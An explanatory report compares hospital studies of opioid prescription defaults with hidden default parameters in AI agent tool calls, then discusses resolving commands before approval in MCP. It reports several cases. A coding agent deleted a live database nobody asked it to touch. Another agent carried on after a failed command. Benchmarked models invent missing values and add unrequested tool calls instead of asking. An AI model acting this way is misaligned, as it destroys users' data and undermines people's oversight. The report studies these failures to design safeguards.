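Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, studied a Wisconsin emergency department that replaced a default of 20 tablets with a blank field in January 2014 without telling its prescribers. The median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 15, and the share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23%. Most of that shift was to smaller quantities, but the share for more than 20 tablets also rose slightly, from 7.1% to 8.8%.

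An emergency department in Memphis removed the same default of 20 tablets for its most prescribed opioid, oxycodone-acetaminophen. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, compared 1,314 prescriptions from the four months before the change with 1,154 from the four months after. The mean fell from 18.16 tablets to 15.35 and the median from 20 to 12. The data run from November 2017 to June 2018, when hospitals and lawmakers across the United States were pressing for fewer opioids. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may be part of that trend.

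The Memphis results varied by role. After the change, emergency physicians, emergency residents and surgical attendings (fully trained surgeons) each prescribed about five fewer tablets, and emergency advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners and physician assistants) prescribed about six fewer. Surgical residents and surgical advanced practice providers hardly changed, prescribing 0.27 and 0.17 fewer tablets, and neither difference was statistically significant. Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default had become a habit for these two groups. They think it less likely that 20 tablets suited these groups' patients, because the surgical attendings treated similar patients and did cut back. The study can't settle the question because it did not record diagnoses or pain scores.

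Other hospitals saw little benefit from removing the default quantity. *Removing default dispense quantity from opioid prescriptions in the electronic medical record* (Zwank, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) found no clinically significant change for two opioids at one center. *EMR quantity autopopulation removal on hospital discharge prescribing patterns* (Villwock, Villwock and colleagues, 2019) examined 53,608 hospital and emergency encounters over four years. After the removal, surgical patients got more prescriptions for fewer than 30 tablets, but nonsurgical patients got more prescriptions for over 30.

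| Study | Default removed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Santistevan and colleagues | 20 tablets | Median fell from 20 to 15 |
| Lord and colleagues | 20 tablets | Median fell from 20 to 12 |
| Montoy and colleagues | 20 tablets, at one of two hospitals | 2.0 fewer tablets with a blank field |
| Zwank and colleagues | 15 tablets | No clinically significant change |
| Villwock and colleagues | Apparently 30 tablets | More small prescriptions for surgical patients, more large ones for others |

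A hospital in Philadelphia made the opposite change in 2015, replacing software that required clinicians to type the number of tablets with a system that listed 10 tablets first. A second hospital in the same group followed a few weeks later. *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% across the two emergency departments. The average number of tablets did not change. Prescriptions for 11 to 20 tablets became less common, but those for fewer than 10 also fell, by 5 percentage points.

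### Why the results differ

A default shifts orders toward the default quantity, so the effect of removing it depends on what prescribers would otherwise choose. When prescribers in Wisconsin and Memphis had to enter a number themselves, they chose medians of 15 and 12 tablets, well below the old default of 20. Delgado's team reports that the default at Zwank and colleagues' hospital was 15 and that quantities there rose after its removal. Clinicians who would have chosen about 15 tablets anyway have no reason to prescribe fewer when a default of 15 is removed.

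Lord and colleagues apply this explanation to both of the disappointing removal studies, saying that the old default was 15 in each. But Villwock and colleagues, who group prescriptions as below, at or above the old default, put that default at 30 tablets. A default that high should have left plenty of room for improvement. The surgical patients did get smaller prescriptions, but the rise in large prescriptions for other patients needs another explanation. Perhaps the default of 30 had restrained some prescribers who would otherwise have ordered more.

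The starting point matters in the same way when a hospital introduces a lower default. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) followed two New York organizations that set the default to 12 tablets, a three-day supply. At an academic practice where about 12% of prescriptions were already that small, the share rose by 11 percentage points. At a network of community clinics where it was already about 44%, the estimated rise was 7 points and was not statistically significant (−2 to 17). An emergency department with a high default therefore has more to gain from lowering it. In *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change*, Delgado told George (2020) that 10% of US emergency departments in a national survey still had defaults of 30 tablets.

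Study design accounts for some of the variation too. Ancker and colleagues estimated the trend before the change and measured the jump from it, and the Bronx trial had control sites. The Wisconsin and Memphis studies had neither safeguard. In Wisconsin, the number of opioid prescriptions per 1,000 discharged patients fell by 30% over the same period. The default affected only the size of prescriptions, so prescribers were probably becoming more cautious for other reasons. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (2024) has the same problem. It reports that surgical prescriptions were 35% smaller five years after a health system in Connecticut lowered its default, but opioid prescriptions across the state fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021.

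With those cautions, the controlled evidence suggests that a default in a visible, editable field has a modest effect of around two tablets per prescription across a mixed group of patients. The effect can be much larger where the patients are alike and the staff follow a standard. The evidence for leaving the field blank is weaker and less consistent. Blank fields probably help most when the old default is far from what people would choose for themselves, which is also relevant to deciding which parameters of an agent's tool should have a default.

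### Why people keep a default

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. *Framing the Default* (2024) describes them as the effort saved by leaving a value alone, the assumption that whoever set it was recommending it, and a preference for keeping things as they are. The third makes the default a reference point, so people judge other options as departures from it rather than on their merits.

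Ancker and colleagues found that, after the change, prescribing the default quantity took 9 keystrokes and prescribing any other quantity took 24. At the community clinics, where the fields had previously been blank, every prescription had taken 24. Yet clinicians there wrote 147 of the small prescriptions in the six months after the change, compared with 148 in the six months before. Saving 15 keystrokes does not seem to have led many clinicians who wanted to prescribe more to accept the default. Prescribers under greater time pressure might respond differently; a surgical resident in Michigan described clicking the default while hurrying between cases.

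That resident was one of 16 surgeons interviewed about the tonsillectomy study. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, found that none of the 16 had noticed the new default, though 10 had written at least one prescription for 12 doses. Several of those 10 were sure the default had not affected them. An email to the surgeons had announced that the order set was changing but did not describe the change.

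This is close to a direct observation of unnoticed defaults, since the number was on the screen each time. It isn't conclusive, because the interviews took place a year after the change and some surgeons may have forgotten it. A surgeon could also have considered whether 12 was enough without realizing that 12 was new.

Many of the surgeons also took the default as advice. "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," said one resident, referring to the record software. Another assumed that the people who built the order set had studied the data. In this case they had, but a prescriber who trusts every pre-filled number will also trust one that nobody has reviewed for years. One attending surgeon thought defaults guided busy residents more than experienced physicians. The San Francisco figures are consistent with this. Physicians there cut their prescriptions by 1.2 tablets, nurse practitioners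 by 2.3 and physician assistants by 2.8, although the last two groups had started higher and so had more room to cut.

The prescribing trials provide the least evidence on whether defaults act as reference points. If they do, prescribers who change a default should still end up closer to it than they would have from a blank field. Testing this requires separating edited orders from accepted ones, but the published results mostly report averages or the share of orders at or below some number. A lower average could come entirely from prescribers who accepted the new default unchanged.

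Research outside medicine suggests that defaults are strong on average but unpredictable. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.83). According to Columbia Business School, this means people choose the preselected one of two options about 27 percent more. The 7.6-point shift in the Bronx is roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

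Effects varied widely around the average. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) notes that the meta-analysis had a heterogeneity score of 98%, meaning that almost all of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Many studies found no effect or a negative one. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the meta-analysis team's article in Behavioral Scientist, reports that the data only partly supported the team's expectation that defaults would work better when they drew on more of the three mechanisms.

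Published studies may also exaggerate the effect, because journals are more likely to print a striking result than a null one. The dispute over this is about nudges in general, which include defaults, reminders, labels and other ways of steering a choice without restricting it. A large meta-analysis had put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed its data with a statistical correction for missing studies, and the estimate fell to 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14). For interventions that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43). That last range includes both no effect and a fairly strong one, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence for this group undecided.

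Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, share the skepticism but make an exception for defaults. They base it on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. The hospital trials are better evidence. Bachhuber and colleagues published their protocol before analyzing any data and counted every eligible prescription at their sites, which leaves little room for selective reporting. The effect they found is well below the uncorrected averages from psychology but clearly above zero.

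### Average shifts and individual errors

The prescribing trials measure how a default changes average behavior. An error is a mismatch in a single case between the order and what the patient needed or the prescriber intended. The 0.19 in Montoy and colleagues' trial doesn't mean that 19% of prescriptions were wrong, and the tablet counts can't be converted into an error rate. Counting errors requires reviewing each patient's record, as in the Sydney audit.

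An average doesn't show how many orders changed, either. The 2.1-tablet fall in the Bronx could have come from most prescribers trimming their orders slightly or from a small minority making large cuts. If the extra 7.6% of prescriptions that came in at 10 tablets or fewer had all dropped from 30 to 10, they alone would have lowered the average by about 1.5 tablets. Most patients would then have received as many tablets as they would have anyway, and a few would have received a third as many. In Philadelphia the average stayed the same while the share of 10-tablet prescriptions doubled, so a study that reported only the average would have missed the default's effect.

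Even a well-chosen default is wrong for many individuals. Chua and colleagues based their 12-dose default on what earlier tonsillectomy patients had reported taking. Twelve is a far better starting point than 30, but the median patient had used only 6.5 doses, and a quarter had used more than 14.

Santistevan and colleagues suggest that a blank field might help here, because the wider spread of quantities they saw could mean that prescribers were fitting the amount to the patient. They did not test this, and they note that each physician may have used a habitual number instead. Villwock and colleagues' data fit the second explanation better. The amount of opioid that hospital inpatients received had almost no correlation with the pain they reported (0.028), and in the emergency department the correlation was slightly negative (−0.086). The pattern was the same before and after the default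 disappeared. Reported pain is only a rough guide to how many tablets someone will need, but if active choice had made prescribers think harder about each patient, the correlation should have improved at least somewhat.

Averages can also hide rare but serious errors such as the tripled phenytoin dose. To find out how often they happen, researchers would need to record, before the screen opens, what prescribers mean to order and then compare it with what they sign.

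## How unstated values enter an agent's command

An agent's software can keep part of such a record with little extra work, because the user types a request before the agent proposes a command. A developer can then compare the request with the passed arguments and the effective arguments. The backup deletion is a simple example of all three.

### One deletion from request to execution

This example and its numbers are invented. A company backs up its billing database every night and has 400 backups, aged 1 to 400 days. Its storage system also holds a snapshot of each backup, a spare copy that an administrator could use to restore it. A user asks an agent to "delete the old backups of the billing database", meaning those older than a year. The `delete_backups` tool has the three parameters described earlier and a new one, `include_snapshots`, which sets whether it also deletes the snapshots.

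1. The agent's model reads the tool schema, which requires only `database`. It writes a call with `database` set to "billing" and nothing else.
2. The approval prompt displays that call. The user recognizes the database and approves.
3. The server checks the call against the schema and accepts it, since no required parameter is missing.
4. The tool's code fills in the other three values and deletes the files.

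| Parameter | Passed argument | Effective argument | What the user had in mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `database` | "billing" | "billing" | "billing" |
| `older_than_days` | none | 30 | 365 |
| `include_snapshots` | none | true | Nothing; the user didn't know about the setting |
| `dry_run` | none | false | false |

The tool deletes every backup aged 31 to 400 days, 370 in total. The user expected it to delete only the 35 aged 366 to 400 days, so the company loses 335 backups that the user meant to keep.

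The age limit determined how many backups were deleted, and the snapshot setting made the loss permanent. Having the dry run off matched the user's intention to delete backups, but a dry run would have reported the figure of 370 before any files were deleted.

The request was also vague. If the user had typed "older than a year", the model would probably have put 365 in the call. The original call would have been correct for a user who counts anything over a month as old, so checking the call alone can't show whether 30 is an error.

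### Parameters the model leaves out

In this example, the model omitted three parameters and the server filled them in. The closest hospital equivalent is software filling in a field that the prescriber left blank, as when it set the daily efavirenz dose to 9 a.m. But a prescriber can at least see an empty field labeled "start time". Someone reading an approval prompt that lists only the passed arguments may not know that the tool has an age limit.

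Pan argued in May 2026 that models use the default value of an optional parameter more often than any other value. Human developers, in Pan's account, read the documentation and set the options that matter, so a default covers only what they overlooked. Pan, an engineer, gives no data for this argument, but other studies allow a partial test.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models ordinary search tasks on commercial web services. In one part, the models saw a service's full list of 20 parameters for a task that needed three. Over 751 calls, they filled an average of 5.4 parameters per call. If those included the three required ones, the models left out about 86% of the other 17, which supports Pan's claim.

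However, the models differed sharply. Two filled in a value they couldn't have known, such as the marker for the next page of results, in every call, while five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field. Pan's description therefore fits some models much better than others. The count also doesn't separate omitted parameters that have a default from those that have no effect when left out.

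Limits on the length of a result are a clearer case. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examines logs from software that trims tool results before coding agents read them. Results often exceeded the limit, but no agent ever requested the next part. There, the preset limit determined how much an agent could learn from a call. The logs cover only one deployment, so agents elsewhere may behave differently. Pan gives the example of an agent that looks for urgent tickets in a list with a default limit of 20 and answers from only those 20. An agent that listed the billing backups before deleting them could undercount them in the same way.

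An agent can even omit a value that the user stated. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) built agents in which a model picks from lists of possible values and conventional code assembles the call. That code leaves out any value equal to the default documented in the schema, which is harmless as long as the schema is accurate. But if the schema lists a default of 90 days and the command actually uses 30, as in the earlier example, then when a user types "older than 90 days", the agent omits the value and the deletion uses a 30-day cutoff.

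### Values the model makes up

If the user hasn't supplied a required value, the model has to ask for it, find it or make it up. If the model makes it up, it passes the value as an argument, so an approver can read it.

The nearest hospital parallel comes from the British focus groups, where a physician couldn't tell whether a colleague had chosen an unusual dose or left a default in place. Similarly, someone who reads `older_than_days: 90` in a prompt can't tell whether the 90 came from the user's words, a company policy or nowhere. None of the hospital mechanisms matches this exactly, because in each one a clinician chose the value or the software had preset it.

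Tzanis and Klontzas also tested nine open-weight models, all small enough to run on one workstation, on 174 requests that lacked a required value. The models invented the missing value in 0% to 62.1% of requests, depending on the model and its settings. Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning, the configuration that was most accurate on complete requests, invented it in 27.6%.

Reasoning before answering reduced these inventions for eight of the nine models. With Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, they fell from 99 requests to 16. With the ninth, Muse Glimmer 30B, they rose from 19 to 33. The study also reports that these models handled at most 5.7% of the incomplete requests correctly, but the scoring required a call with the missing field left empty, so a model that replied with a question got no credit.

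Models sometimes make up optional values too. In the same study, between 5.5% and 19.7% of calls contained at least one invented value, mostly settings the user had never mentioned. These calls are another exception to Pan's rule. The count excludes values that a model copied from the schema, so it misses calls in which the model wrote out the documented default.

Commercial models appear in tests based on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited benchmark. In its multi-turn part, a model carries out a scripted user's requests with simulated tools that trade shares, book travel or manage files. Some conversations leave out a value or a tool for one turn. The model should then ask for what is missing or explain that it can't proceed.

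*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that the benchmark's official scorer skips that turn, so a model loses no points for guessing there. Liu and Han scored the turn themselves. The benchmark pairs each incomplete request with a complete version, and they used the 223 pairs in which the complete version calls for an action that changes something, such as placing an order. A good model takes that action only when the request is complete.

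| Model | Tried to act on complete requests | Tried to act on incomplete requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 48.0% |

Of the 223 pairs, 107 withhold a value and the rest withhold a tool. On requests with a missing value, GPT-5.4 tried to act 11.4% of the time. When Liu and Han added a one-line instruction not to ask, that rate doubled to 22.8%, and the model's official score on those conversations rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. A developer who tunes an agent to the official score may therefore reward guessing.

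Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, counted how often models asked questions instead of how often they acted. GPT-5.4 asked for information at some point in 44.0% of the BFCL conversations with a missing value, Gemini 3 Pro in 85.0%, and the small model Hammer-2.1-7B in 0.5%. The GPT-5.4 figure is compatible with Liu and Han's, because a model can hold back without asking, such as by looking something up. In one conversation, a model filled a missing field with the placeholder "my_token". The user supplied the real value on the next turn, the final state was correct, and the model passed.

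Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran several benchmarks with a single set of instructions and tool-handling code. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on BFCL's multi-turn tests rose from 36.3% to 61.4%, and some other scores fell by similar amounts. The same model could therefore guess more or less often in a commercial product than in any of these tests.

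Models sometimes guess even when they can recognize that a request leaves something out. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognize ambiguity when asked to judge a question, but overwhelmingly answer ambiguous questions directly when asked to answer them. Giving the models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

The tool-call tests with missing values all omit required parameters. In the backup example the missing values are optional, so the schema doesn't indicate that anything is missing. The code in Tzanis and Klontzas's own agents detects an empty required field, and the agents correctly reported the missing value in 86.2% to 93.7% of the 174 requests. When an optional field is empty, the agents don't ask about it and the tool uses its default. Models probably ask about optional values less often than the benchmark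 figures suggest, but none of these studies measured this.

### Form fields the user leaves blank

Even when a server asks for a value through an elicitation form, the answer may not come from the user. *Capabilities*, a page in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation for version 1 of its TypeScript software kit, describes an option called `applyDefaults`. When a client turns it on, the kit fills each field the user left blank with the default from the form's schema. The option is part of the kit, not the MCP specification, so other clients may treat blank fields differently.

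Suppose the backup tool requests the age limit through a form with a default of 30 days, and the user submits the form without typing anything. The server receives 30, just as it would if the user had typed the number. The developer added the form so that the user would choose the limit, but the value came from the default.

This route most closely matches hospital order entry, especially the 16 Pennsylvania reports in which the software had filled in a field that someone had left blank. The default is hidden if the box looks empty, but only unnoticed if the form displays the 30 and the user submits it without thinking.

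### Targets that come from the surroundings

Some values come from the state of the computer or account the agent is using. A cloud provider's command-line tool can read the account and region from a settings file. A code-publishing command may act on whichever branch is open, and a shopping site may charge the saved card. In the backup example, the company might have databases named "billing" in both its live and test systems, so which backups the tool deletes would depend on the machine's current settings.

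A closer parallel than the hospital mechanisms described so far would be a physician who enters an order in the wrong patient's chart. The open chart determines who gets the drug, even though the physician never types a name. In the earlier cases, the order was for the right patient but had a wrong detail.

A target can also be ambiguous because the agent sees only part of the data. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests such as canceling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. They varied what the agent's search returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead with the irreversible action. They tested 36 earlier models and, separately, three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

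| What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a limit mentioned in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
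| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are far more careful than the earlier ones when something in the result points to a second record. When nothing does, they act almost as often as they would with a single match. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any model. If every lookup gives the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent has the same information in both cases, so it must be equally likely to act before asking a question. It can avoid the error only by asking every time, even when there is just one record.

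The same reasoning applies to hidden defaults. If the schema of `delete_backups` doesn't mention the 30-day default, even a perfect model can't warn the user about it. It could still ask what the user means by "old", because the request itself is ambiguous.

To see what harm this does in a longer task, the researchers took a simulated retail service and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the second customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

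Users can reduce some of these errors by stating their assumptions. In another set of tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and the search result included a count showing that the folder held one item. The 27 agents that usually acted when a folder really was empty deleted this one an average of 67% of the time if the user said nothing about its contents, and 28% if the user said it was empty. The agents could check the user's statement against the count. A user who writes "this should remove about 35 files" might similarly prompt an agent to count first, though the study didn't test that.

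### Values the application adds and values the server discards

The application that runs an agent can add values after the model has written its call. AudioCodes, a communications company that offers AI agents, explains in its *Default tool parameters* documentation how a developer can preset a parameter such as an access key or the version of a web service. The software sends these values with the request but keeps them "completely hidden from the LLM". This protects the access key, and developers can also add values as a safeguard. But if the approval prompt shows only what the model wrote, the person approving the call can't see the added values either.

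The clinical counterpart is a setting that a hospital applies centrally, such as the automatic stop that ended an antibiotic after 48 hours. Centrally set values can go out of date without anyone noticing. AudioCodes' example sets a version dated August 2024, which stays in effect until someone edits it.

A server can also discard a value that the agent did pass. Li and colleagues searched a commercial database for people at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service expected the range as "51,200". When the researchers wrote "51-200", it reported success and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit.

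They then sent deliberately altered values to services from 27 vendors. Where the schema contained a rule that software could check, all 111 faulty calls produced an error message. Where the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed silently, by returning nothing, ignoring the value or reinterpreting it. The tests covered only services that read data and ran through a platform whose operator is affiliated with the researchers.

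A wrong parameter name can have the same effect. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services, one rejected it and four ignored it. In the backup example, the agent might write `older_than: 365` instead of `older_than_days: 365`. The prompt would show the right number and the user would approve it, but a tool that ignored the unknown name would still delete everything older than 30 days. This resembles the enoxaparin case, in which the pharmacist entered the right day and a link between two programs changed it.

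### Actions nobody requested

An agent can also add whole tool calls to a request. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and health care, and counted the tools they called. Checking an account balance takes one lookup, but an agent may also retrieve savings details and card information. Every model called more tools than the minimum, from 1.18 times as many (DeepSeek-V3) to 2.39 times (DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

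The wording of the request affected the number of extra tool calls more than anything else the researchers varied. Precise requests produced almost no extra calls, while vague versions of the same requests produced about 2.7 times the minimum number of calls. The researchers counted any tool that the user's words didn't strictly require as excess, so some of the extra lookups may have been welcome. DeepSeek-V3's low figure isn't clearly a good sign, because the model also missed the most required tools.

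The clinical counterpart is an order set that adds a drug the physician didn't think about. However, someone wrote the order set in advance and could have reviewed it, whereas an agent assembles its bundle on the spot. The `include_snapshots` default also resembles a checked item in an order set, since it adds a second deletion to the one the user requested.

The next table applies each route to the backup example. The last column assumes that the approval prompt lists only the passed arguments.

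| Route | In the backup example | Closest hospital mechanism | What the approver sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The server fills an omitted parameter | The tool uses 30 days | Blank filled by the software | Nothing |
| The model makes up a value | The model writes 90 days | No exact match | The value, but not its origin |
| The client fills a blank form field | The user submits an empty form, and 30 goes to the server | Blank filled by the software, or unchanged default | Depends on the form |
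| The surroundings supply the target | The settings point to the live system | None of those described | Nothing |
| The application adds a value | The application turns on snapshot deletion | Centrally applied setting, such as an automatic stop | Nothing |
| The server discards a passed value | The tool ignores a misnamed 365 | Overwritten entry | A value that has no effect |
| The agent adds actions | The agent also deletes old log files | Bundled item | Each extra call, if it needs approval |

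### Two incidents

In July 2025 a product manager published an account of losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's agent for running commands in a terminal. He had asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. When Windows is told to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it gives the file the folder's name instead. Each file therefore took the same name and replaced the one before it.

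The agent's main mistake was assuming that the folder existed. The move command's default, which is to rename a file when the destination folder is missing, then turned that mistake into a loss of data. If the command had stopped with an error instead, the files would have stayed where they were. The command's text didn't show that it would rename files, so a reader would have needed to know both the default and that the folder was missing.

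The second incident resembles the snapshot setting in the backup example. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with access credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. But the volume held the live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too.

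The default explains the loss of the backups, because the call removed them without mentioning them. It doesn't explain why the agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, or why it could use an access key that allowed this. The request also went through without a person confirming it. A prompt listing the effective arguments would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had been required to stop and show it to someone.

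## Showing the complete command before approval

An approval prompt that copies the agent's call shows exactly what the client will send, but it is incomplete if the server adds values afterward. Even a client that fully follows the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can show an incomplete prompt, because the inputs it should display are only the arguments in the agent's call.

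The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a similar step in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. The service pauses and passes the function's name and parameter values to the application, which asks the user for a yes or no. The guidance also warns that reviewers who get only the proposed action, without its potential consequences, will treat the review as a formality.

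A client can't show the complete command from the tool schema alone, because the schema omits some values. *Dependencies*, a page in the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python software kit, gives the example of a bookshop tool called `reserve_book`. The tool's schema has one parameter, the title, but the tool also needs the stock level, which the server looks up. The model can't see this second parameter, and the server ignores any value a client sends for it. This is a sensible way to stop a model from inventing a price or a permission, but it means that only the server can list every value the tool will run with.

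### Resolving before approving

The server can fill in the values before the person approves instead of after. For the backup deletion, this would take five steps.

1. The agent proposes a call to `delete_backups` with `database` set to "billing".
2. The server fills in every default, looks up anything that depends on the current account or machine, and works out which files the command would delete. It deletes nothing.
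3. The client displays the effective arguments and the expected effects.
4. The person approves, rejects or changes a value. After a change, the server repeats step 2, because the new value may alter the effects.
5. The server runs exactly the version the person approved, or refuses if anything in it has changed.

The preview in step 2 should run the same code as the real deletion. If a developer writes a separate preview function, it may use a default of 90 days while the deletion code uses 30, and the prompt will then reassure the user with wrong information.

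This sequence also reveals when the server discards a value. If the agent passes an age limit of 365 under the wrong parameter name, a resolved prompt shows the default of 30 that the tool will actually use.

MCP doesn't require any of this, but a developer can build it with the protocol's existing parts. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lets a server that asks the user for input partway through a call attach a string named `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to resume. The client sends the string back when it repeats the call with the user's answer. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a server that replies to a deletion request with "Delete 3 files?" and a required yes-or-no field. The backup server could put the whole resolved command in its question. The yes-or-no field should start empty,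 because MCP also allows a default there and a box already set to "yes" would defeat the purpose of asking.

With existing clients, many users would see two prompts for one deletion, because a client that follows the specification shows the passed arguments before it sends the first call. The client could safely skip that prompt only if it knew the server would ask before acting. Other clients can't display a server's questions, and the protocol forbids servers from sending them any. Körbächer recommends that a destructive tool refuse to run for such clients instead of going ahead without an answer.

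*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a draft addition to MCP, might help with the double prompt. It proposes a `tools/resolve` request, in which the client sends the arguments it intends to use and gets back a description of that particular operation. A file tool that can both read and delete would be marked as read-only when the agent only wants to read. Because the aim is to cut needless prompts, the server returns warnings such as "destructive" and not the effective arguments. The same exchange could also carry those arguments, but they aren't among the proposal's possible extensions, which cover costs, permissions and rate limits.

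Resolving a command before approval protects people only from honest mistakes. A malicious server could report a limit of 365 days and then delete with a limit of 30, and neither the client nor the user would know. MCP already requires clients to distrust a tool's description of its behavior unless it comes from a trusted server, and clients should treat a resolved command with the same caution.

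### Tying the approval to one version

For step 5, the server must be able to recognize the version that the person approved. It can store the resolved command and give the client a reference number. Alternatively, it can compute a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if any part of the underlying data changes. The server hashes the effective arguments and the list of files when it prepares the prompt. When the approval arrives, it resolves the command again, hashes the result and compares the two codes. If they differ, it refuses to run the command and prepares a new prompt.

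In MCP, the server can put the hash or the command itself in `requestState`. That string passes through the client, so the server has to assume someone may have tampered with it. In Körbächer's example, the string lists three files to delete and records that the user has not yet confirmed. A dishonest client replaces the files with a system file, marks the confirmation step as finished and sends the string back. The server then deletes the system file as though the user had agreed.

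The specification therefore requires servers to protect any string that affects what they do, for example with a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. It also recommends that the string include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a hash of the original request's main parameters.

These measures don't fully cover defaults, because a hash of the original request covers only the arguments that were passed. Suppose that in the backup example a developer changes the default from 30 days to 7 while the prompt is open. The request still contains only "billing", so its hash still matches, and a server that fills in the default again would delete 393 backups instead of the 370 the user approved. Körbächer advises developers to leave out of `requestState` anything the server can safely work out again from the original arguments. A default can't safely be worked out again, because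 it can change between the prompt and the deletion. `requestState` therefore has to contain the effective arguments or a hash of them.

Some values change even if nobody edits a setting. "Latest" may mean version 2.3 of a program when the person approves and version 2.4 a minute later. "Current account" may mean the test account until someone switches the machine to the live one. The set of backups past the 30-day limit also changes, since another backup passes it every night. Before showing the prompt, the server should replace each of these with a fixed value, such as a version number, an account number or a cutoff date.

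A fixed list of files also limits the damage if someone submits the same approval twice. Deleting the listed files a second time has no effect because they are already gone, but running "older than 30 days" again a month later deletes another month of backups. The expiry time makes a repeat less likely, but the MCP specification notes that neither expiry nor the other recommended checks guarantees that an approval works only once. A server that needs this guarantee has to record which approvals it has already used.

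The comparison can also be too strict. If the hash covered the company's entire storage system, any new file would invalidate the approval, and the user would have to approve the same deletion repeatedly. The Python kit has a related problem when a question includes a freshly generated value, such as the exact time. Each retry changes the question, so the earlier answer never matches, and the server keeps asking until the client reaches its limit. The hash should therefore cover only the values and files in the prompt.

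Web services already use this kind of check for single records. Under the design rules published as API Improvement Proposals (AIP), a service can attach a code called an ETag to each record. The ETag must change whenever the record does. A client editing the record sends back the last ETag it received, and the service rejects the edit if that ETag doesn't match the current one.

### Kubernetes, Terraform and validate-only requests

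Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, has a dry run that fills in defaults. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that developers built it because the earlier dry run ran on the user's own computer and never contacted the server. The earlier version therefore couldn't show that the server would set some fields to "potentially unexpected values", or that add-ons would then change other fields.

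A request marked `dryRun=All` goes through all the normal stages except storage. The server fills in the defaults, applies the add-ons' changes, checks the result and returns the finished object. Kubernetes guarantees that this has no side effects. If an add-on can't meet that guarantee, the server rejects the dry run.

The preview can still differ from the real run. Random names, timestamps and some network addresses usually differ, and the documentation warns users not to rely on any field that an add-on sets. The dry run was built partly to show changes made by add-ons, so it is least dependable for some of the values it was meant to reveal.

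Kubernetes doesn't link the dry run to the real request, either. The client sends a separate request, and the server fills in the defaults again. For some updates, the client includes the version number of the object it last read, and the server rejects the update if the object has changed since. That check doesn't detect a default that an administrator changed in the meantime. Previewing a change and making it require the same permissions, so an agent that can run the preview can also make the change without it. Something other than those permissions has to enforce the approval.

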